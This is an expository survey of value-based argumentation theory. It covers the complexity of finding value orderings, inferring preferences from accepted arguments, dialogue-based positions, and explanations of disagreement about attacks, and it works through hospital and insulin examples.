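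Finding an ordering that rejects a given argument is no easier than finding one that accepts it. If we add an argument that has the same value as *f* and is attacked only by *f*, an ordering rejects the new argument exactly when it accepts *f*. Finding an ordering that fits a longer but still incomplete list of verdicts is also NP-complete, since a proposed ordering is still easy to check.

Establishing a forced preference from one verdict is harder still. Bench-Capon and colleagues consider two audiences, one committed only to ranking a value *v* above a value *w* and the other only to the reverse, and ask whether the first could accept a given argument while the second could not. For an observer who knows only that an audience accepts the argument, this is the same as asking whether *v* over *w* is a forced preference. She has to find a fitting ordering with that preference and show that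 no ordering with the opposite preference fits. They prove that the problem is complete for Dᵖ, a class whose problems each combine an NP question with the complement of another.

### Trying every ordering

These results concern the worst case as frameworks grow. With five values, an observer can try all 120 orderings and find every one that fits, and so every forced preference. Kim and colleagues call this method impractical at ten values, though a present-day computer could probably manage it for a modest framework. Fifteen values have about 1.3 trillion orderings.

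The 3-SAT translation needs two new values for each variable. If the number of values is fixed, trying every ordering takes time proportional to the size of the framework. Bench-Capon and colleagues remark that legal examples typically have few values relative to the number of arguments, so brute force is often enough.

One can also avoid trying orderings that differ only in irrelevant ways. The relative rank of two values matters directly only if an argument promoting one attacks an argument promoting the other. Kim and colleagues use this fact in a proof that represents an ordering by which value it ranks higher in each such pair. In the hospital's dispute, arguments promoting health and arguments promoting thrift never attack each other, so there are four cases to try instead of six. With ten values in a chain, where attacks occur only between arguments promoting adjacent values, there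 are 512 cases.

*Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation* (Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson, 2012) presents an algorithm that starts from the argument in question and works back through its attackers. To improve average running time, it examines only the orderings it needs to settle the argument's status.

If only a few verdicts are missing, the observer can try each way of filling the gaps and apply the fast method to each completed set. Ten missing verdicts give 1,024 sets to test, even if there are fifty values. Trying every ordering instead is practical when there are few values, so the hard cases are those with many values and many missing verdicts.

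### Frameworks with a fast method

The structure of some frameworks limits guessing or makes it unnecessary. In the easiest case, each value has only one argument, and each argument is accepted under some ordering. The more interesting cases are those where two arguments share a value.

Kim and colleagues give an example about a city development project, with two arguments each about sustainability (*s1*, *s2*), economics (*e1*, *e2*) and traffic (*t1*, *t2*). Suppose the audience accepts *s1*. Argument *s2* attacks *s1* and has the same value, so the audience must reject *s2*. Only *e2* attacks *s2*, so the audience must accept *e2* and rank economics above sustainability. But *e1* attacks *e2* and has the same value, and only *t2* attacks *e1*, so traffic must rank above economics. Nothing attacks *t2*, so the audience can accept *s1* if it ranks traffic first, economics second and sustainability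 last.

At each step, the newest defender's value ranks above all the earlier ones, and any value not yet used can go at the bottom of the ordering. A new attacker can therefore succeed only if it shares the newest defender's value. If no value has more than two arguments, there is at most one such attacker, so the explanation is a single chain.

Kim and colleagues show that the problem stays hard even with at most two arguments per value. This refutes Dunne's conjecture that such a limit would make it easy, which was plausible given the above. Each step may have several possible defenders, and the one that suits the current step may attack a defender chosen earlier. Kim and colleagues use such conflicts to encode 3-SAT again. The problem also stays hard if the framework contains only one attack between arguments with the same value, which refutes Dunne's other conjecture that limiting the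 number of those attacks would make the problem easy.

The conflicts disappear if the arguments divide into two groups with attacks only between the groups, because all the defenders then belong to one group and can't attack one another. Kim and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for this case. The hospital's dispute qualifies, with *a* and *c* in one group and *b* and *d* in the other.

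| Restriction on the framework | Finding an ordering that accepts one argument |
|---|---|
| One argument per value | always possible |
| At most two arguments per value, attacks only between two groups | polynomial time |
| At most two arguments per value, at most one attack within a value | NP-hard |
| At most three arguments per value, attacks forming a tree | NP-hard |
| Values divided into two groups, attacks between values only across the groups | NP-hard |
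| Extended graph of bounded treewidth | linear time |

The fourth row is Dunne's result, as Kim and colleagues report it. It is surprising because many hard problems become easy on trees, including the main ones about Dung's original frameworks. This one stays hard because two arguments on distant branches can promote the same value, and ranking that value to suit one argument also affects the other.

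Kim and colleagues therefore propose an extended graph, which joins two arguments if one attacks the other or if they share a value. They prove that the problem can be solved in linear time if this graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree, stays below a fixed limit. The problem also takes linear time if both the number of arguments per value and the treewidth of the graph of attacks between values stay below fixed limits. Their proof uses a general theorem that supplies an algorithm automatically, and they say this algorithm leaves much room for improvement.

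The extended graph joins every pair of arguments that share a value, so its treewidth can be low only if each value has few arguments. The result is therefore most useful for disputes with many values and few arguments for each. For the legal examples, which have a few values with many arguments each, trying every ordering is still simpler.

In *Properties of Random VAFs and Implications for Efficient Algorithms*, Dunne and Atkinson study typical frameworks rather than worst cases. They generated random frameworks with 100 to 400 arguments and 6 to 20 values, and counted how many contained at least one argument that every ordering accepts. As attacks became more frequent, the share fell from almost all to almost none, and the drop was sharper in larger frameworks. Accepting such an argument reveals nothing about an audience's values. In a framework without one, every acceptance an observer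 records rules out at least one ordering. The experiment did not time any algorithm, and disputes between people may be quite unlike random graphs.

The paper also includes a quick test that can explain some rejections. The test is to find an argument *y* that attacks the rejected argument and would be accepted in a framework containing only the arguments that share *y*'s value. Under any ordering that puts *y*'s value first, *y* is accepted and the argument it attacks is rejected. The test can miss a fitting ordering. For example, *b* attacks *a*, but *c* defeats *b* among the privacy arguments alone, so the test finds nothing, even though *a* is rejected under T > P > H.

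### Positions

Doutre, Bench-Capon and Dunne (2005), in *Explaining preferences with argument positions*, approach incomplete evidence from the viewpoint of someone who hasn't yet settled her preferences. She sorts the arguments into those she wants to include (desired), those she wants to leave out (rejected), and those she doesn't mind either way about (optional). Their example is a politician drafting a programme. He wants the arguments for his core objectives and must avoid any argument for raising taxes because it would lose votes. He will accept any other argument if it helps.

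A position contains all the desired arguments, none of the rejected ones and possibly some optional ones. It must be admissible under some value preferences, and every optional argument in it must help to defend a desired one. Building the position produces these preferences, so they do not have to be known beforehand.

An observer can use the same scheme by treating the arguments she knows the audience accepts as desired and those with no recorded verdict as optional. The scheme's rejected class does not match a recorded rejection, because it only leaves an argument out of the position. Nothing has to defeat that argument, so the audience may still accept it. To explain a recorded rejection, the observer must also require that some accepted argument defeats the rejected one.

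### Four ways to answer an attack

Bench-Capon and colleagues present the construction as a dialogue. A proponent puts forward the desired arguments. If one desired argument attacks another, the proponent must rank the attacked argument's value higher, and if these preferences contradict one another, the attempt fails. An opponent then names outside arguments that defeat a member of the position and that no member defeats in return. The proponent has four possible answers, tried in this order:

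1. Add an optional argument that is certain to defeat the attacker, either because the two share a value or because the preferences already recorded put its value higher. It must not conflict with the position.
2. Make the attack fail by ranking the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.
3. Add an optional argument that does not conflict with the position, along with a preference that guarantees that it defeats the attacker.
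4. Add an optional argument that does conflict with the position, along with whatever preferences are needed to defeat the attacker and to make the conflicting attacks fail.

The order of the answers is meant to keep the proponent flexible. A new argument may bring new attackers, and a new preference limits every later answer. Bench-Capon and colleagues consider a preference the greater commitment, so the first answer adds only an argument and the second adds only a preference. The third and fourth add both, and the fourth usually needs more preferences than the third.

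In the hospital's dispute, let *a* be desired and the rest optional. The opponent names *b*. Because *c* attacks *b* and both promote privacy, the proponent can use the first answer and adds *c*. The opponent then names *d*, which attacks *c*. Nothing attacks *d*, so the proponent has to use the second answer and rank privacy above thrift. The resulting position is {*a*, *c*} with P > T.

That is one explanation of why the board accepts *a*, but P > T is not a forced preference, because two of the five orderings under which the board accepts *a*, H > T > P and T > H > P, rank thrift above privacy. The proponent could have used the second answer at the start, ranking health above privacy, and stopped with {*a*} as the position. So choosing the least committing answer at one step does not always give the smallest commitment overall, and an observer who ran the dialogue once would miss the other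 explanation.

Bad choices can also lead to dead ends, forcing the proponent to backtrack. The paper suggests answering an attacker with an argument of the same value where possible, since that works under any ordering, and choosing preferences that keep optional arguments available for later. These rules may save time, but if one argument is desired and all the others are optional, finding a position that holds under some complete ordering is still the NP-complete problem. The difficulty is in choosing which optional arguments to include, because once the observer has done so, the adapted form of ranking from the top quickly finds such an ordering if one exists.

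### Preferences that the dialogue fails to record

The dialogue has a gap similar to the one in FIND AUDIENCE. Suppose *b* is desired and *d* is optional. The opponent names *c*, and the proponent adds *d* and records T > P, as the third answer requires. Now suppose *b* and *d* are both desired. Argument *d* is already in the position, and its attack on *c* succeeds as long as privacy and thrift remain uncompared. The opponent therefore has no move, and the dialogue ends with no preferences, a less informative answer than in the first case even though more is known about the board. But under the three orderings that rank privacy above thrift, *c* is accepted and *b* is rejected.

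The dialogue can even approve a set that is not accepted under any complete ordering. The example comes from another part of the same paper by Bench-Capon and colleagues. Arguments *y* and *z* both attack *x*, while *u* attacks *y* and *w* attacks *z*. Arguments *u* and *z* promote a value A, and *y* and *w* promote a value B. If A ranks higher, *w* cannot defeat *z*, and *z* defeats *x*. If B ranks higher, *u* cannot defeat *y*, and *y* defeats *x*. So *x* is not accepted under any complete ordering, but if *x*, *u* and *w* are all desired, both counterattacks succeed while A and B are uncompared, and the opponent again has no move.

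The published proof shows that the answer is correct for partial orderings. An observer who wants a complete ordering should make the proponent record a preference whenever a counterattack's success depends on one.

### The position that Hal and Carla can share

Bench-Capon and colleagues apply the dialogue to a fuller version of the insulin case, on which the legal theorists Coleman and Christie reached opposite verdicts. In this version, taking Carla's insulin also puts her life at risk unless someone pays for a replacement. The case has twelve arguments and four values: Hal's life (LH), Carla's life (LC), Hal's wealth (WH) and Carla's wealth (WC). Statements of fact promote truth, which every audience ranks first.

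| | Argument | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hal should take the insulin | LH |
| 2 | Hal should not take it | LC |
| 3 | Hal should compensate Carla | LC |
| 4 | Carla has money | truth |
| 5 | Carla should buy more insulin, to spare Hal's money | WH |
| 6 | Carla has no money | truth |
| 7 | Carla should not buy more insulin | WC |
| 8 | Hal has money | truth |
| 9 | Hal has no money | truth |
| 10 | Even if Carla has money, Hal should not take the insulin | WC |
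| 11 | Even if Hal has money, he should not compensate Carla | WH |
| 12 | Carla should buy more insulin, to save her own life | LC |

Suppose Hal and Carla both have money. Each must accept what is true, so arguments 4 and 8 are desired. Hal wants 1, because he doesn't want to die, and Carla wants 3, because she wants compensation. Hal wants to leave out 2 and 10, and the other arguments are optional. The task is to find which audiences could accept 1, 3, 4 and 8 together.

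Most of the attacks need no new answer. Argument 2 attacks 1 because Carla may die, but 4 defeats 2 because she can afford more insulin. Arguments 6 and 9 contradict the facts in 4 and 8, which attack them in return.

Two attacks remain. Argument 10 attacks argument 1 for the sake of Carla's wealth. No argument attacks 10, so adding an optional argument cannot help. The proponent must use the second answer and rank Hal's life above Carla's wealth. Likewise, argument 11 attacks argument 3 for the sake of Hal's wealth, and no argument attacks 11, so the proponent must rank Carla's life above Hal's wealth. The dialogue ends there, with no optional arguments added.

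Both preferences are forced, because neither attack could be answered any other way. Of the 24 orderings of the four values, half satisfy LH > WC, and half of those also satisfy LC > WH, which leaves six. All six support the position, since none of its other defences depends on how these four values rank.

An observer also needs to be careful about which arguments to record as rejected. Hal leaves argument 10 out of the position, but every ordering accepts it because nothing attacks it. If the observer recorded it as rejected, no ordering would fit.

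The paper compares the result with five audiences, one of which treats Hal and Carla equally and therefore has ties:

| Audience | Ranking | Compatible with the position? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LH = LC > WH = WC | yes |
| 2 | LH > LC > WH > WC | yes |
| 3 | LH > WH > WC > LC | no, because WH ranks above LC |
| 4 | LC > LH > WC > WH | yes |
| 5 | LC > WC > LH > WH | no, because WC ranks above LH |

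Audience 3 represents a selfish Hal or a self-sacrificing Carla, and audience 5 represents a selfish Carla or a self-sacrificing Hal. The position excludes both audiences. The ranking for audience 3 is probably a misprint, since it puts Carla's wealth above her life. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* analyses a closely related version of the example, with freedom in place of wealth. Its selfish Hal ranks his own life and freedom first, then Carla's life, then her freedom. The corresponding ranking here is LH > WH > LC > WC, which the position also excludes.

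Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that nobody ranks a person's freedom above that person's life, since one has to be alive to exercise it. If we assume the same about wealth, only six of the 24 orderings remain before we consider any arguments. The shared position then excludes two of these, audience 5 and the corrected audience 3. The other four all rank both lives above both people's wealth, but differ over whose life and whose wealth comes first.

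## Inferring preferences between arguments, and values that nobody has labelled

The methods so far all start from a framework in which someone has labelled each argument with the value it promotes. Minutes and transcripts rarely contain such labels. Without them, an observer can infer how an audience ranks the arguments themselves, or look for labels and rankings that together explain what she has observed.

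### Ranking the arguments themselves

Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos (2024), in *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation*, infer preferences between arguments with a method they first published in 2018. Given a Dung framework and a set of accepted arguments, they list the sets of preferences that would produce that set. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument above its attacker, which is Bench-Capon's defeat rule applied to a ranking of arguments instead of values.

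The method looks at attacks between accepted and rejected arguments, and it treats them in one of three ways:

- A rejected argument attacks an accepted one, and no other accepted argument attacks the attacker. The attack has to fail, so the accepted argument must rank higher.
- An accepted argument attacks a rejected one that does not attack back. The method requires this attack to succeed, so the accepted argument must rank higher or tie.
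- A rejected argument attacks an accepted one, but another accepted argument attacks the attacker. The attack may succeed or fail, so the accepted argument can rank higher, tie or rank lower.

Their example has five arguments. A and C both attack B, C and D attack each other, and D attacks E. Without preferences, this framework has two preferred extensions, {A, C, E} and {A, D}. Preferences can explain why an audience holds one of these positions and not the other.

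| Accepted set | Attacks that must fail | Attacks that must succeed | Attacks that may do either | Preference sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C, E} | D on C, so C > D | A on B, so A > B or A = B; C on B, so C > B or C = B | D on E, so E > D, E = D or D > E | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 |
| {A, D} | C on D, so D > C | A on B, so A > B or A = B; D on E, so D > E or D = E | none | 2 × 2 = 4 |

All 12 sets for {A, C, E} contain C > D, and all four sets for {A, D} contain D > C. No other preference appears in every set for either position. Mahesar and colleagues also compute "unique" preferences, which appear in some set for one position but in none for the other. A unique preference need not appear in every set for its position. For instance, E > D is unique to {A, C, E}, but only four of the 12 sets contain it.

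The totals do not measure how much each verdict leaves open, because the method lists some relations that make no difference to the verdict and omits others. It lists all three relations between D and E for {A, C, E}, but omits the relation between B and C for {A, D}.

A simpler method by Mahesar, in *Computing Argument Preferences and Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, returns a single set of preferences with a reason for each. In one example, A and D attack each other, A attacks B, B attacks C, and the audience accepts A and C. The method returns A > D, because A defends itself, and C > B, because A defends C. The reasons are useful, but the audience need not prefer C to B. As long as A defeats B, the audience can accept C however it ranks the two. The three-case method leaves that comparison open.

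### Rankings that the list omits

Mahesar and colleagues describe their search as exhaustive within the three cases and prove a completeness theorem, but the three cases do not cover every ranking that fits.

Suppose an audience ranks C above both B and D, and ranks B above A. A's attack on B fails, but C still defeats B. C also defeats D, so the audience accepts no argument that defeats E. The accepted set is therefore {A, C, E}, yet none of the 12 listed sets contains B > A, because the method requires both A and C to defeat B when one is enough. The same either-or condition appears in the problem where the accepted set is fully known.

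Four pairs of arguments have an attack between them, and each pair can be ranked in three ways, which makes 81 combinations. All of them are consistent, because the pairs form a chain from A to E. {A, C, E} is the only preferred extension in 24 of them, those where C ranks above D and B does not rank above both A and C. The method lists only half of these 24. Its list for {A, D} is complete, because in that case only A can defeat B and only D can defeat E.

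The completeness proof shows that the algorithm finds every preference the three cases generate, but not that the cases generate every preference set that fits. Ranking from the top avoids this problem if one gives each argument its own value. For {A, C, E}, it only requires B to come after A or C, and D to come after C.

The published pseudocode also differs from the text in that it counts a defender only if nothing attacks it, whereas the text allows any other accepted argument to be a defender. C defends E against D, but D attacks C, so a program that followed the pseudocode would require E > D and list four sets instead of 12.

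Neither version is right in general. In the ring of arguments from the 3-SAT translation, for example, *p* attacks *q*, *q* attacks *r*, *r* attacks *s*, and *s* attacks *p*. If the audience accepts *p* and *r*, which defend each other, the version in the text allows all four arguments to tie, but then every attack succeeds and {*q*, *s*} is an equally good extension. It also allows the combination *p* = *q*, *q* > *r*, *r* = *s* and *s* > *p*, which is circular. The pseudocode rules out the four-way tie by requiring *p* > *s* and *r* > *q*, but one of the four sets it lists combines these preferences with *p* = *q* and *r* = *s*, which is also circular. The requirement is also stricter than necessary, since either preference would be enough if *p* also defeats *q* and *r* also defeats *s*.

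Another limit for inferring values is that the method has no step that reports when no preferences can produce the given set of arguments. In an appendix, Mahesar and colleagues list two preference sets for {C}, but both give {A, C, E}. No preferences can exclude A, because nothing attacks it.

The method also requires that no accepted argument attack another. This rules out two of the three sets that the hospital board could accept, because *b* attacks *a* in {*a*, *b*, *d*}, and *d* attacks *c* in {*a*, *c*, *d*}. This restriction lets the method work whether a theory deletes failed attacks or reverses them. But the method cannot use the clearest evidence of how an audience ranks two arguments, which is that the audience accepts both even though one attacks the other.

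### The cost of listing every set

Each undecided pair multiplies the number of preference sets by two or three, so the list grows exponentially. Mahesar and colleagues measured this on random frameworks, averaging ten for each size and density of attacks. They tested preferred and stable extensions as well as grounded ones. The grounded extension is the most cautious of Dung's standards. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and adds whatever those arguments defend, directly or through others. The averages include the following:

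| Type of accepted set | Arguments | Attack probability | Preference sets | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 9 | 0.50 | 50,088 | 9 seconds |
| Grounded | 11 | 0.50 | 352,546 | 28 minutes |
| Grounded | 12 | 0.50 | 2,190 | 0.06 seconds |
| Preferred | 16 | 0.25 | 20,480 | 25 seconds |
| Preferred | 16 | 0.75 | 48 | 0.003 seconds |
| Stable | 15 | 0.25 | 73,677 | 48 seconds |

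They call the method impractical beyond 12 arguments for grounded extensions and beyond 16 for the other two. The averages are noisy, as the drop between 11 and 12 arguments shows. The grounded extensions at 12 arguments were also smaller, averaging one member instead of two.

For preferred and stable extensions, frameworks with more attacks tended to produce fewer preference sets. This is probably because more pairs of arguments then attack each other, and such a pair often allows only one preference. A nonempty grounded extension always contains an unattacked argument. That argument's attacks go in only one direction, and it can defend other arguments, so more comparisons stay open.

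Most of this work is writing out the combinations. The 12 sets for {A, C, E} contain no more information than three conditions: C ranks above D, and neither A nor C ranks below B. Even in the largest frameworks, preference sets averaged fewer than 30 preferences each. An observer who wants to know what an audience must prefer can use the conditions without listing every set.

Mahesar and colleagues instead offer an approximate algorithm, which chooses at random wherever the full method would list alternatives. It took at most about a millisecond on the frameworks in the first experiments and a few milliseconds on frameworks of up to 60 arguments. It is approximate only in that it returns one preference set instead of all of them. If that set contains A > B, the observer cannot tell whether the verdicts require that preference or the algorithm picked it at random.

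They also checked each preference set from both algorithms by applying it and recomputing the accepted set. Every set passed. This check can detect incorrect sets, but it can't show whether the algorithms missed any.

### Preferences between assumptions

Several arguments may rest on the same assumption, so a preference about that assumption affects them all. *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2020) adapts the three cases to a theory that represents shared assumptions directly. In assumption-based argumentation, an argument is a deduction from assumptions by fixed rules. Each assumption has a contrary, and one set of assumptions attacks another if the contrary of some assumption in the second set can be deduced from the first.

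In their example, Alice asks a recommendation system how to travel between two cities. The assumptions are that she takes the plane, that she takes the train, and that the vehicle is air-conditioned. The plane and the air conditioning together imply that she travels by air, which is the contrary of taking the train. The train and the air conditioning together imply that she travels by ground, which is the contrary of taking the plane. The plane with air conditioning and the train with air conditioning are therefore both defensible positions. If Alice chooses to go by ground, the system infers that she prefers the train to the plane.

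Mahesar and colleagues suggest that the system could also learn that she prefers air-conditioned vehicles. Their model does not support this inference, because both positions include air conditioning and she would have made the same choice without it.

The inverse problem is harder when several assumptions attack together. In this theory, such an attack fails and turns back on the attackers if the target ranks above at least one of them. Suppose two rejected assumptions jointly attack an accepted one that nothing else defends. The method lists three possibilities: the accepted assumption ranks above both attackers, above the first and level with the second, or above the second and level with the first. It omits the case where the accepted assumption ranks above one attacker and below the other, although the attack fails there too. As before, the completeness claim covers only what these three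 cases generate.

Hung and Huynh extended this line of work to groups in *Revealed preference in argumentation* (2021). According to Mahesar and colleagues, the paper uses answer sets (the solutions to a problem written as logical rules) to reveal the hidden preferences of a group of agents.

### Explaining why people recognise different attacks

People may disagree about which arguments defeat which, as well as about which arguments to accept. Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, ask when differences in values could explain disagreement about defeats. Each of several agents reports some arguments and the attacks she recognises between them. The observer does not need to know which value each argument promotes, how the agents rank those values, or even the full set of attacks.

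They call the collection of reports rationalisable if a common set of attacks, one value label for each argument and a ranking of the values for each agent can together produce every report. Each agent must report exactly those attacks between arguments she knows that are defeats for her. A ranking may contain ties and leave some values uncompared.

The running example is a city council's debate about banning diesel cars from the centre. The argument for the ban promotes environmental responsibility. One objection, which concerns social fairness, is that artisans can't afford new vehicles. Another, which concerns infrastructure, is that electric cars have too few charging stations. A reply to this second objection is that the city can build more stations. One councillor ranks the environment and infrastructure equally, and both above fairness and the economy.

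Three attacks fail for her, including the artisans' attack on the ban. The argument about charging stations still defeats the ban, but the proposal to build more stations defeats that argument, and nothing defeats the proposal. She therefore accepts the ban. An observer who sees only the attacks she recognises has to work out whether some ranking would explain the missing attacks.

Suppose first that the observer knows the common attacks and can choose the labels freely. Airiau and colleagues prove that an agent's report has an explanation exactly when it meets three conditions:

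- She reports only attacks that exist.
- The attacks she ignores do not form a cycle.
- If a chain of ignored attacks leads from *x* to *y*, she does not report an attack of *x* on *y*.

If an audience ignores an attack, it ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. A cycle of ignored attacks would therefore make the ranking circular. In a chain of ignored attacks, each argument's value ranks above that of the argument before it, so a direct attack from the first argument to the last must also fail.

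If each argument is already labelled with a value, the same conditions apply to the values. The agent cannot ignore an attack between two arguments with the same value, and the preferences implied by the attacks she ignores must not form a cycle. A chain of preferences can also pass from one argument to any other with the same value, even if neither attacks the other, so more of her reports can conflict with the attacks she ignores.

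When the observer doesn't know the common attacks, she can use every attack that at least one agent reports. Adding others would only create more unreported attacks to explain. She can then test each agent separately. Values cannot explain some disagreements. If one agent reports that A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, and another agent knows all three arguments but reports no attacks, the second agent would have to rank the values in a circle.

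Whether rankings can leave values uncompared also affects which reports they can explain. Suppose A attacks both B and C, B attacks C, and an agent reports recognising every attack except A's attack on C. She must rank C's value above A's. If she has not compared B's value with either of the others, the other two attacks succeed, which explains her report. A complete ranking cannot explain it, even with ties. Under a complete ranking, A's attack on B succeeds only if A's value ranks at least as high as B's, and B's attack on C succeeds only if B's value ranks at least as high as C's. A's value would then rank at least as high as C's, which contradicts her ranking of C's value above A's.

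Because a value ordering has no ties, each report of whether the agent recognises an attack between two different values settles one preference. The attacker's value ranks higher if she recognises the attack and lower if she ignores it. Unlike verdicts on arguments, these reports create no either-or conditions, so the observer only has to check that the preferences are not circular.

### How many values an explanation needs

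An observer who invents the labels can also choose how many values there are. Airiau and colleagues show that if the labels are free and rankings can leave values uncompared, giving every argument its own value never makes an explanation harder to find. Preferences between individual arguments are the extreme case of value-based argumentation, in which each argument has its own value. So many values can fit the reports too easily, so an observer may want to know whether fewer would do, but limiting the number can make the problem much harder.

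| Known or required | Agents | Finding an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | one | always possible |
| Nothing, or the attacks, the labels or both | several | polynomial time |
| Attacks known, limited number of values, complete rankings | one | polynomial time |
| Attacks known, at most two values, all agents know the same arguments | several | polynomial time |
| Attacks known, limit of three or more values | several | NP-complete |

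The first row is trivial because the observer can take the agent's report as the full set of attacks and assume that she ranks all values equally. With one agent, the test can fail only if the observer already knows something about the attacks.

The hardness result in the last row comes from graph colouring, the problem of colouring the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two points joined by a line share a colour. Airiau and colleagues turn each point into an argument and each line into an attack. For every pair of arguments, they add an agent who knows only those two and reports no attack between them. If there is an attack between the two, that agent ignores it, so the arguments must have different values. The values act as colours, and an explanation with at most *k* values exists exactly when *k* colours are enough.

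The proof depends on agents knowing different arguments. Airiau and colleagues left open whether the problem is still hard with three or more values when all agents know the same arguments, and with two values when they know different ones. They also left open the case of one agent with a limited number of values and incomplete rankings.

Requiring complete rankings can greatly increase the number of values needed. In one family of frameworks, three values are enough if an agent can leave some pairs unranked, but with complete rankings the number grows in proportion to the number of arguments. These frameworks are contrived, and Airiau and colleagues cite an experiment by Greige (2016) in which requiring complete rankings almost never increased the number of values needed for random reports.

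### What an agent's silence means

An agent may fail to mention an argument because she has never heard of it. She may also know it and choose to leave it out. Airiau and colleagues test how much this matters on an example from earlier work by Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2007), with six arguments and three agents:

- The first agent reports that A and B attack each other and that E attacks F.
- The second reports that B attacks C, C attacks D, and F attacks E.
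- The third mentions only E and F, and reports that E attacks F.

Two values are enough if the agents don't know the arguments they leave out. E and F promote different values, and the remaining arguments can promote either one. The second agent ranks the two values in the opposite order from the other two agents. Two values are also enough if each agent accepts every attack that involves an argument she leaves out.

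If the agents reject all such attacks, there is no explanation, because the third agent would have to ignore both A's attack on B and B's attack on A, and so rank each argument's value above the other's. Airiau and colleagues also consider that some values may be taboo, so that an agent avoids every argument promoting them. In that case, no argument an agent mentions can share a value with one she leaves out, and the example needs five values. The number of values an observer infers can therefore depend on what the observer assumes about the arguments agents leave out.

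A successful explanation does not establish that the agents differ in their values. Airiau and colleagues point out that people may instead interpret the same argument differently, especially when their knowledge is incomplete. Finding no explanation is more informative, because it means that differences in ranking alone cannot account for the reports, given the assumptions about attacks, labels and silence.

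### What value labels add

The hospital's dispute shows how labels turn separate preferences into an ordering. Suppose the board accepts {*b*, *d*}. The three-case method requires *b* to rank at least as high as *a*, and *d* at least as high as *c*. It doesn't restrict how *b* compares with *c*, because *d* defends *b* against *c*. The method therefore gives 12 preference sets, and its two requirements don't connect *d* with *a*.

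Only the labels connect the two requirements. Arguments *b* and *c* both promote privacy, so they have the same rank. If no values tie, this gives the ordering found earlier, T > P > H. The board must therefore rank thrift above health, although no argument about thrift attacks an argument about health.

Labels also let an observer apply a preference inferred from one dispute to another. Suppose the hospital debates whether to put cameras in its wards, and an argument for privacy again attacks an argument for health. If the observer ranks only the arguments, she cannot infer anything about the cameras from the board ignoring the attack in the records dispute, unless a chain of further preferences connects the two pairs of arguments. But if the board ignores that attack because it ranks health above privacy, it must ignore the attack in the camera dispute as well.

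With ten such disputes and separate rankings for the arguments, the board could recognise or ignore the attacks in 1,024 combinations. With shared labels and a single ordering, it can only recognise all ten or ignore all ten. With the labels, we can therefore predict the board's response to a new argument and find evidence against the supposed ordering. A list of preferences between individual arguments allows neither unless the new argument is already connected to the old ones.

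This advantage depends on the labels being right. If the board ignores the attack in the records dispute but recognises the one about cameras, no single ordering of health and privacy fits both. The board may be inconsistent, or it may distinguish between keeping medical records confidential and not being watched in bed, in which case the observer has put two values under one label. Giving them separate labels would remove the contradiction, but she could then no longer use her evidence about records to infer how the board ranks health against not being watched.

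## When more than one ordering fits

Even with correct labels and a verdict on every argument, an observer may find several value orderings that fit. If the hospital board accepts {*a*, *b*, *d*}, she can work out that privacy ranks last, but not whether the board prefers health to thrift, so she can report only the set of orderings that fit. Further verdicts on the same dispute sometimes shrink that set. They don't help if the dispute never made the board choose between two values, and they can mislead her if she has the arguments, labels or facts wrong.

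### How much the verdicts leave open

In the patient-records example, *d* (thrift) attacks *c* (privacy), *c* attacks *b* (privacy), and *b* attacks *a* (health). The three values have six orderings.

| What the observer knows | Fitting orderings | Forced preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The board accepts exactly {*b*, *d*} | 1 | T > P, P > H, T > H |
| The board accepts exactly {*a*, *b*, *d*} | 2 | H > P, T > P |
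| The board accepts exactly {*a*, *c*, *d*} | 3 | P > T |
| The board accepts *b* | 3 | T > P |
| The board accepts *a* | 5 | none |
| The board accepts *d* | 6 | none |

Suppose the observer initially considers all six orderings equally likely. She then has a 1/2 chance of seeing {*a*, *c*, *d*}, which leaves three orderings; a 1/3 chance of seeing {*a*, *b*, *d*}, which leaves two; and a 1/6 chance of seeing {*b*, *d*}, which leaves one. On average, 2.33 orderings remain. This average depends on what she believed beforehand. If she already knew that the board puts health first, only two orderings would be possible, and she could tell from the accepted set which one the board holds.

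She could also count forced preferences, but this can understate the evidence, since the audience's acceptance of *a* rules out one ordering without forcing any preference. A partial ordering can't always express what she has learned either. It can for {*a*, *b*, *d*}, because the orderings that fit are exactly the two in which H > P and T > P. But five orderings fit the acceptance of *a* alone, and no partial ordering of three values agrees with exactly five complete orderings.

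### Why an ordering stays open

The verdicts of the board that accepts {*a*, *b*, *d*} don't reveal how it ranks health against thrift, because no argument for either value attacks an argument for the other. Swapping two such values when they are adjacent in an ordering changes no verdict, so verdicts can reveal their order only through a third value ranked between them, like privacy in T > P > H.

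With {*a*, *c*, *d*}, more than one ordering also fits because the board rejects *b*, so an observer can't tell from the verdicts whether *b*'s attack on *a* would have succeeded. An observer who could see the outcome of every attack would have an average of 1.67 possible orderings instead of 2.33. The remaining uncertainty arises because the dispute contains no conflict between health and thrift, so more information about the dispute wouldn't resolve it.

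Some rejections impose either-or conditions, which also leave more than one ordering possible. For example, if privacy, thrift or both must outrank health, four of the six orderings fit, and no two values are ranked the same way in all four.

A framework can reveal every possible ordering only if each pair of values has at least one attack between them. Ten values make 45 such pairs. Each verdict is a yes or a no, so *m* verdicts can distinguish at most 2ᵐ orderings. Ten values have 3,628,800 orderings, so at least 22 verdicts are needed. Real records will need more, because some arguments get the same verdict under every ordering, and some verdicts can be worked out from others. In the hospital's dispute, the verdict on *d* never changes, and the verdict on *c* is always the opposite of the verdict on *b*.

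### Critical pairs

Dunne and Bench-Capon define critical pairs in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* (2004). Their motive is that different jurisdictions may rank the same values differently, and a lawyer might want to know which of these differences could change whether her argument is accepted. An ordered pair of values (*v*, *w*) is critical for an argument if the argument is accepted under some ordering with *v* above *w* and under no ordering with *w* above *v*. An observer who sees an audience accept the argument can therefore infer from that one acceptance that the audience ranks *v* above *w*.

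Ranking thrift over privacy is critical for *b*, because *b* is accepted only under orderings that rank them that way. The reverse ranking is critical for *c*. No pair is critical for *a* or *d*.

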